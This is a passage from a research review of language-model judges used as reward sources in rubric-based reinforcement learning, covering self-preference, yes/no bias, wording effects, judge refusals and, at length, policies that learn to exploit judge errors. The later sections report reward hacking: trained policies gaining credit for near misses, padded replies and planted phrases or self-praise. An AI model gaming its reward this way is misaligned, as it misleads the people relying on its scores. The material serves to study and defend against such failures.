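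Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate the 1,600 SummEval news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely a rater's scores on one criterion matched that rater's scores on another. A high alpha means that the rater hardly distinguishes the criteria.

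| Rater | Average agreement between criteria |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 |

By this measure the judges separate the four criteria about as sharply as experts do, but not in the same way. A judge can therefore give clearly different scores for the four criteria and still confuse one criterion with another. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency tended to go together (0.43), while Gemma 3's tended to go in opposite directions (−0.42). Gemma 3's scores for coherence and fluency tended to go together (0.53), but the experts' did not (−0.17).

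*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, by Li and Chaturvedi (2026), tests for that kind of mixing more directly. For each criterion, they split texts into two groups with the same spread of human scores on that criterion. In the first group, a text's other qualities were about as good as the one being judged, and in the second, they were much better or worse. A judge that ignores the other qualities should do equally well on both groups. All ten models did significantly worse on the second group for at least some criteria, even though they scored each criterion separately. Human annotators agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, so the human labels are unlikely to explain the difference.

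The two results are compatible, although both studies used SummEval. Average scores can differ between criteria even if the judge scores a fluent but false summary too high on accuracy, or a clumsy but accurate one too low. The first error matters more for training, because a policy can produce many fluent replies that contain false statements.

In Li and Chaturvedi's tests, telling the judge to ignore the other criteria left the average gap between the groups almost unchanged. Replacing ratings with several yes/no questions, as in *CheckEval*, narrowed the gap on news summaries for all three judges tested but widened it on conversations. A method that splits a summary into single facts and checks each against the article did much better. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, its gap on consistency was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 20.5 points for an ordinary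 rating. So making each question too narrow for style to affect the answer may help more than asking many questions or restricting the answers to yes and no.

### One question at a time or the whole checklist?

Separate calls cost more, so it matters whether they also improve training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority answer of three stronger models.

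Putting the whole checklist into one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also passed replies more often, especially on questions in the first part of the list. On science questions, it often gave all eight replies in a group the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, the share of such groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%.

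The effect on the trained policies was smaller. Separate calls gave the better average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, often by less than the variation between repeated runs, and for a 7-billion-parameter policy each method scored higher in two comparisons. A developer with a capable judge and short responses can probably save money by not using separate calls, but this is riskier with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

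Separate calls also can't remove errors that come from the response. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways, and the judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors with separate calls and 96.8% with the whole checklist in one call.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Asking many questions usually cancels out the judge's errors, but the gain can be small. The next table gives the scores of Zhang and colleagues' trained policies when the judge answered true or false to one question at a time. GPT-OSS-120B assigned the final scores, from 0 to 1.

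| Policy | Training judge | HealthBench | Medicine test set | ResearchQA | Science test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 | 0.266 | 0.371 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 | 0.280 | 0.383 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 | 0.313 | 0.558 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 | 0.321 | 0.557 | 0.522 |

The larger judge did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But for Qwen3-1.7B its lead was at most 0.008, despite having about seven times as many parameters as the smaller judge. The comparison may also overstate GPT-OSS-20B's performance, because the final grader belongs to the same model family and may score responses similarly.

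Changing the answer format could improve the policy while making the judge less accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 led to better policies than true/false answers in seven of eight comparisons, but the judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings. The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't strictly comparable, because a rating gets partial credit for being close. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from.

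Their own data give a reason to doubt that ties explain everything. When GPT-OSS-20B answered the medical evaluation questions for Qwen3-1.7B without writing a critique, the share of reply pairs with identical rewards rose from 34.8% to 69.4%. Yet the trained policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on the medicine test set, almost the same as with critiques (0.261 and 0.321).

Accuracy does matter when a judge is very poor. In the *Soft-SVeRL* experiments, an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge produced no improvement, even with good questions. Above that level, the number of errors may matter less than what triggers them. For example, a judge might always be right, except that it answers yes to every question when a reply contains a certain phrase. If 5% of replies contain the phrase and the correct answer to half of all questions is no, the judge would be 97.5% accurate when tested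 before training. A judge that errs at random on 10% of questions would be only 90% accurate, but it would be safer to train on, because the first judge's accuracy falls to 50% once the policy learns to put the phrase in every reply.

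## Which systematic biases do judges show?

A judge's errors do the most harm in training when something specific triggers them. Researchers have traced errors on yes/no questions to who wrote the response, a general tendency to favour one answer and the wording of the question. Some judges also decline to assess harmful text.

### Do judges favour their own responses?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses, or those of related models, relative to those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models, each of which judged its own responses and those of the other eleven. In two of the test sets, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program can determine every correct answer. LiveCodeBench's questions ask whether a piece of code passes a particular test. HealthBench's medical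 questions have no certain answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different developers.

They measured self-preference as a ratio:

ratio = false positive rate on the judge's own responses / average false positive rate on unrelated models' responses

Unrelated models are those from other model families. A ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to credit a failure when the response is its own. A judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a ratio of 1.

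| Judge | Code: own failures credited | Code: others' failures credited | Code: ratio | HealthBench: own | HealthBench: others' | HealthBench: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
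| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 is high largely because it rarely credited other models' code with passing tests it had failed. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrongly credited their own code on 38.0% of the tests it failed, but GPT-5 did so for other models' code on only 1.9% of failed tests. If that rate had been 5%, its ratio would have been 7.6. The difference between the two rates is 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku, so GPT-5's bias is about twice Haiku's by this measure, rather than twelve times by ratio. GPT-5's own failures made up only a small part of the test, so the bias had little effect on its overall accuracy in judging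 code, which was the highest of any judge at 97%.

Eight of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own code. On HealthBench, six clearly favoured themselves and four did the opposite, including both Llama models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. It is unclear why the Llama models did this. They wrote the weakest medical responses, and obvious failures are easier to catch, but their ratios barely changed when the researchers compared them only with other weak models. On IFEval, most ratios were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's IFEval ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed instructions.

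A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to credit its own code as the other model's, depending on the model. These figures are rough because each comparison had only 209 to 247 shared failures. Mistakes being harder to spot explains more of GPT-OSS-120B's result, since its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in one group of programs that judges generally found hard to assess.

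Studies of overall judgements, without checklists, suggest a similar mixture. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and might have voted for another model's wrong answer too. After they corrected for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because the answers are better. Harmful self-preference, where the judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the judge did badly itself. This is a problem when one model is both policy and judge, because the judge is then least reliable on the tasks where the policy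 most needs correcting.

### How large is the effect, and what causes it?

On HealthBench, self-preference was large enough to change a ranking. With each judge's average leniency subtracted, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Gemma 3 4B also overrated two larger models in its family, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1. These figures treat a panel of models' scores as correct, so some of the apparent overrating could be the panel's error.

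Questions that describe a fault, such as "Is overly verbose", are only slightly more vulnerable to self-preference, multiplying its odds ratio by 1.08. Topic had a larger effect, with a multiplier of about 2.1 for questions on emergency referrals and on global health, and 6.5 for those on communication, though the last could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.1 and 38.

One possible cause of self-preference is that the judge recognises its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges whether they had written each response. On code, the overall self-preference ratio was 1.88 for responses that the judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it did not claim. Length may also contribute. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on code rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own responses to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.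 There was less support for a third possible cause, that judges favour text they find predictable, because self-preference on code remained even among the most predictable responses. These are correlations, so the real cause could be something else that varies with recognition or length.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that writing out a long chain of reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. On IFEval, however, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.48 and 1.71 as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. With high-effort reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose to 92% from its default of 84%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. All these ratios have wide uncertainty.

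Panels help more. When the largest judge from each of five families voted on code, the ratio for GPT-5's responses fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no member's reduction was statistically significant. Shared errors limit how much a panel can help, and these five judges agreed more than chance would predict even on questions that every response had failed.

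Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't support their claim that panels work mainly because their members are accurate. It relates a panel's make-up to the average of its members' individual ratios, not to the ratio of the panel's vote, and that average is *higher* when the members are more accurate.

### What if the judge and the policy are the same model?

In QA-LIGN, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so at the start of training it is in effect grading its own responses. Much of the resulting self-preference is harmless under GRPO, because a bonus given to every response in a group cancels out. Uniform strictness cancels out in the same way.

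The self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured raises the false positive rate, so it helps poor responses more than good ones rather than giving all of them a fixed bonus. This narrows the differences within a group but, on average, preserves the order. For example, if GPT-5 correctly credited every passing test, the average reward for a passed test would exceed that for a failed test by 0.98 on other models' code and by 0.62 on its own. GPT-5's learning from its own judgements would be noisier, but still in the right direction.

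A judge's preference is dangerous when it favors features that only some of the responses have. Suppose three replies each deserve 0.6, but one opens with a summary, as the judge's own writing usually does. If the judge gives that reply 0.7, its advantage is +1.41 and the others get −0.71, so training makes summaries more common without improving the content. A policy built from the same model as the judge is likely to produce such features from the start, so training can reinforce them immediately, while a policy from another model family may only come across them later.

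The fixed part of the bias matters again when the responses being compared come from different models. In DPO, for instance, if only one response in a pair comes from the judge's own model, self-preference can decide which one the policy learns to imitate. It can also make a trained model look better than a rival if the judge used in training also does the final evaluation. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any models to test this.

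### Do judges lean towards yes or no?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do too by comparing neutral and yes/no versions of the same questions. For example, a neutral prompt asked whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void", and the yes/no version asked, "Is this clause valid?" On 3,394 English questions about legal texts, all five models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version. For GPT-4o, the count rose from 1,265 in the neutral version to 2,145 in the yes/no version. The models showed no consistent pattern on German and Polish questions.

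Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means, but the evidence that the meaning doesn't matter rests on a comparison with the wrong option. One version of the prompt asked, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the option equivalent to "void" under the neutral prompt, when it should be compared with the count for "valid". GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "valid" 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". In both versions, then, the models moved away from "valid" rather than towards the word "no". The neutral prompt always listed the "valid" option first, so that prompt may itself have been biased.

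The direction of the bias also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions, such as whether someone who will *probably* be at a party *might* be there. They defined a model's lean as its accuracy when the correct answer is yes minus its accuracy when the correct answer is no, so lean ranges from +1 for a model that always answers yes to −1 for one that always answers no. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the reward gap that a judge with the same error rates would leave.

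| Model | Accuracy when yes is correct | Accuracy when no is correct | Lean | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.8% | 9.5% | +0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 64.2% | +0.10 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 81.6% | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23.3% | 89.5% | −0.66 | 0.13 |

The two Claude models lean in opposite directions but would leave almost the same gap. A strong lean is more serious because it limits the gap, which can't exceed 0.16 when the lean is 0.84 in either direction. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a real judge, since the questions were deliberately tricky and most of the models that can reason before answering had reasoning switched off or set low.

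A modest, constant bias towards "yes" or "no" cancels out within a GRPO group, but a strong one can give every reply the same score, so the policy learns nothing from that group. The harm is greater at QA-LIGN's gates, where a judge biased towards "no" would often fail good replies alike and so obscure the differences between them.

### Does the wording of a question change the answer?

Two questions with the same meaning should get the same verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, worded each of twelve rules for counselling dialogues in four ways: as a plain requirement, as a negated sentence with the same meaning, with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and with an exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). The versions with a condition and with an exception also mean the same as each other. Six inexpensive models judged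 60 dialogues translated into Korean and 144 short cases built for the test, using Korean and English versions of the rules.

The odds of models disagreeing with one another were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception versions as for plain requirements. Individual models also contradicted themselves. With the English rules, they gave different verdicts on the plain and negated versions 12.1% of the time, and on the conditional and exception versions 11.0% of the time. With the Korean rules, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. When two equivalent questions get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, so at least 6% of the verdicts on the plain and negated English versions were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because the test can't detect cases where a judge is wrong both times.

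The flip rate varied a lot between models. On the short Korean cases with Korean rules, it was 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude models may have had an advantage, because Claude drafted the rules and cases and nobody reviewed them before the experiment.

In one case, a counsellor ended by summarising the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted this under the plain rule, but judged that it violated the negated Korean version, which says roughly that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Its explanation correctly noted that the counsellor did summarise, but the model applied the rule backwards. A developer who checked only the explanation would have missed the mistake.

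Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, found a similar weakness in judges of generated images, this time using human labels. They worded questions about forbidden features in two ways. If an image should show a non-wooden bench, the judge was asked either "Is the bench wooden?", where the correct answer is "no", or "Is the bench non-wooden?", where it is "yes". On 600 images, the negated wording reduced all eight judges' agreement with people. The six instruction-tuned models lost 7.8 to 18.8 points of Cohen's kappa on a 100-point scale. Larger size helped little; InternVL3.5-38B, for example, fell from 69.5 to 52.6. The drop per question was probably smaller, because an image counted as correct only if the judge got every object and feature right.

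The wording of a negation also affects accuracy. In the logic test by Hasan and colleagues, models answered 52.3% of questions correctly when they began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 33.6% when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. A score that far below chance suggests that it interpreted the question differently than intended, since "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the listener to agree. The question is as much at fault as the model, but the judge's answer would still produce the wrong reward.

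### Can the question alone predict the verdict?

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges react more to the question than to the response. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge responses to HealthBench and trained a small classifier to predict its verdicts from the question's text alone. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

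But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because few responses satisfy a demanding question and "no" is usually a safe guess. The researchers also found words such as "fail" and "not" more often in questions that received a "no". Some HealthBench questions describe faults, such as failing to give accurate information, and a "no" to these means the response avoided the fault. Part of this pattern may therefore reflect good responses.

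In their next, more telling test, another model wrote two responses for each of 493 questions, one meant to satisfy the question and one meant to violate it. The judge assessed both correctly in only 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. Based on the published counts, it credited 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the question and 40% of those meant to violate it, a reward gap of just 0.20. The researchers inspected the responses by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the question as intended.

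They also reversed the meaning of 1,000 questions and kept the responses the same. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for those from Llama. In nearly all the others, the judge answered "no" to both the question and its opposite. Bagaria and colleagues count all of these as inconsistent, which is too strict. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them, so "no" is the right answer to both questions. All three tests used the same small judge from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

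### How should developers phrase the questions?

It is safest to ask whether one thing is present in the response. Developers often prefer "yes" to mean "good" throughout. In QA-LIGN's overview, for example, Dineen and colleagues frame each sub-question so that "true" is the ideal answer. For harmful content, this requires asking about an absence, as in "Does the response avoid providing specific steps or tools to cause harm?" A plainer version would be "Does the response provide specific steps or tools to cause harm?", with the scoring program treating "no" as a pass.

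*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* does this for faults, with a judge that answers only "present" or "not present". This could also limit some forms of cheating, because a response that tricks the judge into saying yes to everything would lose points on the fault questions. However, a judge may answer "yes" to a fault question such as "Is overly verbose" because it rates the response favorably. HealthBench's official grading prompt includes two worked examples to prevent this confusion.

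Questions about absence also take more work to answer. A judge can credit "Does the reply give the tree's height?" as soon as it finds the number, but it has to read the whole reply to confirm that there are no factual errors. The judge prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore separates the two types and, for questions about absence, requires the judge to check the entire reply before giving credit and to state what it looked for and found.

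It is best to keep conditions and exceptions out of the question where possible. Instead of asking whether a counsellor held back advice unless the client had asked for it, a developer can ask separately whether the client asked for advice and whether the counsellor gave any, then have a program combine the answers. If a complicated question is unavoidable, the developer can estimate how often the wording decides the verdict by asking the judge two equivalent versions on a few hundred responses. In Han and Kim's experiment, asking the judge to explain its reasoning before answering also increased agreement between models, from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones.

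### What if the judge refuses to answer?

Some models trained to decline harmful requests also decline to assess harmful text that someone else wrote. QA-LIGN uses an uncensored judge for this reason, although Dineen and colleagues don't report how often safety-tuned judges refused. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used a judge fine-tuned only on examples of helpful behaviour because it had higher *precision* when labelling disallowed content, meaning that a larger share of the replies it flagged contained such content. Safety training may therefore also make a judge more likely to flag harmless replies.

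The effect of a judge's refusal on training depends on how the program handles the missing answer. Suppose a response fails eight of QA-LIGN's 14 harmlessness dimensions and gets perfect grades on the other six. Its harmlessness score should be (6 − 8) / 14, or −0.14. If the judge refuses to assess the eight failed dimensions and the program ignores them, the score becomes 1, the maximum. Counting a refusal as a failure avoids this, but it also penalises harmless replies on sensitive subjects. A careful answer to someone who mentions self-harm could lose marks because the judge refuses to assess it, and the policy would learn to avoid such conversations.

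Some developers try to prevent refusals through the prompt. The prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tells the judge to answer without apologising or refusing and to treat the user's request and the response only as text to inspect. It also tells the judge to grade a refusal by the *policy* like any other response. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, as Mu and colleagues do, may help too, because the program can still compare them when the judge's most likely next word is the start of an apology. But the result could still reflect the judge's bias against the topic, so a developer would need to check it against human labels, particularly on harmful and sensitive text.

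## How do policies exploit a judge's wrong answers?

Random errors in a reward can do little harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. The policy still reached 72% on a test, against 76% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues instead used a checker that credited wrong answers containing the word "python". Their policy ended up solving 0.6% of its arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% without the fault.

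In both cases above, the researchers planted the errors in an otherwise reliable program. Two experiments from 2026 examine checklists and language-model judges instead. Scale AI, a training-data company, trained policies against judges whose errors arose naturally. Researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere added a known bias to the reward and observed the policy learn to exploit it.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

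*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026) compares four runs that used GRPO to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run used either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, each prompt with its own checklist, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference judge, a panel of three frontier models, far less often than GPT-OSS-120B did.

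The same panel then checked the policy's replies to 300 test prompts in each field, every 25 training steps. The researchers looked at the questions that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the policy's replies at steps 100 and 125 get these verdicts.

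| Question | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members answering yes, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say to cool the burn under running water? | 3 | no | yes | 3 |
| Does it say to take off rings near the burn? | 2 | no | yes | 0 |
| Does it say when to see a doctor? | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| Does it warn against using ice? | 4 | yes | yes | 0 |

The first three credits are new and have a total weight of 6. Of these, the panel unanimously rejects only the one about rings, which has a weight of 2, so the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. The credit for the ice question is also wrong, but it doesn't count because it isn't new. The credit for the doctor question doesn't count as wrong because one panel member accepted it.

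| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected most of what GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. The researchers repeated the medical run with this judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of their new credits that the panel unanimously rejected still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smaller policy.

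The rates are hard to interpret on their own, because a policy can have a high exploitation rate without exploiting anything. For example, a policy that has stopped changing might satisfy 30% of its questions, while at each check the judge credits a random 15% of the unsatisfied questions and a random 90% of the satisfied ones. From one check to the next, 8.9% of all questions (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.15) would gain credit wrongly and 2.7% (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.90) would gain it rightly. The exploitation rate would be 77%, although the policy had learned nothing. Part of the measured rise could therefore reflect real learning slowing down, which leaves random changes in the judge's answers as a larger share of the new credits.

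But random errors can't explain why the two scores diverged. If the judge's error rates had stayed constant, its reward would have risen and fallen with the share of questions the replies satisfied. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The policy's word probabilities suggested a similar turning point.

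Scores on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, followed the same course. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, using checklists that doctors had written.

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the policy's score rose until step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain as training continued. (The researchers put the loss at 25%, which doesn't match their published scores.) The policy still finished well above where it started, with about 60% of the improvement that the stronger judge produced. The policy trained with the stronger judge avoided this decline, though it also exploited what the checklists left out.

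### Would the result hold in repeated runs?

The Scale AI team trained each combination of policy, judge and field only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the comparison. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran most pairings of policy and judge two to four times, on school mathematics problems. The judge decided only whether a solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table shows how often three Qwen2.5 judges accepted wrong solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

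| Judge's parameters | Before training | Steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

The larger judges were harder to exploit, but even the best of them became about three times as likely to accept a wrong solution. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low. Size did not reliably predict how exploitable a judge was across model families. Against the same policy, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 76% of wrong solutions, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

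Averaged over repeated runs, no pairing of policy and judge raised the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any check, and several lowered it a great deal. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by about five points, so that policy could have learned more from a better reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain even with that direct reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

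Wang's policies and judges were much smaller than Scale AI's, and the reward was a single verdict on a maths solution, which is simpler than a checklist. Wang's results still support the main comparison, since policies exploited better judges less. The results also suggest that GPT-OSS-120B's stable exploitation rate may not last if a developer trains for longer or uses a more capable policy.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

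Across the four Scale AI runs, the training judges gave 53,447 new credits that the whole panel rejected. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each question with the judge's and panel's explanations and had it describe the judge's mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions by type of mistake. These invented examples again concern a minor burn.

| Type of mistake | Share | Question | What the reply contains |
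|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound question | 36.0% | Does the reply say to cool the burn and take off any rings? | "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Does the reply say not to put butter on the burn? | "Cover it loosely with cling film." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Does the reply say to see a doctor if the burn is larger than the person's hand? | "See a doctor if the burn worries you." |

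In the first example, the judge answers yes to the whole question although the reply never mentions rings. Almost all compound errors were of this sort, and the rest involved lists with too few items. The judge made these mistakes even though it had explicit instructions to answer yes only if the reply met every part.

In the second, a reader might infer that butter is a bad idea, but the reply doesn't say so. In about half the errors of this type, the reply instead left out a reason or qualification. For instance, a judge might credit a reply for explaining why ice is harmful when the reply only says to avoid ice.

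The third reply is on topic but leaves out the size of the burn, which the question is about. Less often, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one, such as a damp cloth instead of running water.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between medicine and science or during training. This suggests that the policy didn't settle on one trick. All three types reward near misses, so a policy can gain by touching on many likely topics without getting each one exactly right. The growth in medical replies fits this explanation, since they became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. But a longer reply can also correctly satisfy more questions, so length alone doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting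 near misses.

The nearly even split between the types is approximate, because a missing reason could count as either unstated content or half of a compound question. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to identify the requirement the judge had failed to enforce, which did not allow for cases where the judge was right and the panel was wrong.

### Could the panel be fooled too?

The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the panel's verdicts. Medical and science experts had checked those verdicts, but only on replies from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody compared the panel with experts on replies from the trained policies, whose replies are the most likely to mislead a judge.

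Replies that fool the training judge can also fool other models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct both before and after training. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to a panel of three models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), two of which had played no part in the training. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it. In the run with the smallest increase, it accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and 55% of those from after.

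The judges in Zhou's panel had at most 12 billion parameters, and the policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A panel of frontier models should do better, but policies may still mislead it. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against small judges that reasoned before scoring, and the resulting replies also misled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

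If Scale AI's panel made the same mistakes as the training judges, the published exploitation rates are too low. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds for a related reason, since one panel member's yes is enough for a credit to count as deserved. But the panel may also unanimously reject a reply that deserves credit, which would make the published rates too high. The comparison between the two training judges is more reliable than any single percentage because the same panel checked both.

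### Planting a known bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, avoids part of this problem by making the judge's error known in advance. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the reply against the checklist in the normal way, giving a *clean score* from 0 to 1. The other looks only for a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase. The policy's reward is

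reward = clean score + α · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. A reply with a clean score of 0.6 that contains the phrase earns 1.1, and so beats a reply with a clean score of 0.9 that doesn't. The researchers can track the two parts separately and see exactly how much of the reward comes from the planted bias.

The clean score is itself a model's judgement. Two of the researchers graded replies sampled from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095. That is close enough for the clean score to show large trends, but the clean judge surely has its own biases, which the policy could also exploit.

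They planted four biases, one per run:

- **Wording:** "empower" and related words in one set of tasks, and closings such as "feel free to ask" in the other.
- **Tone:** blessings and warm or reassuring endings.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the reply is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed three-part structure.

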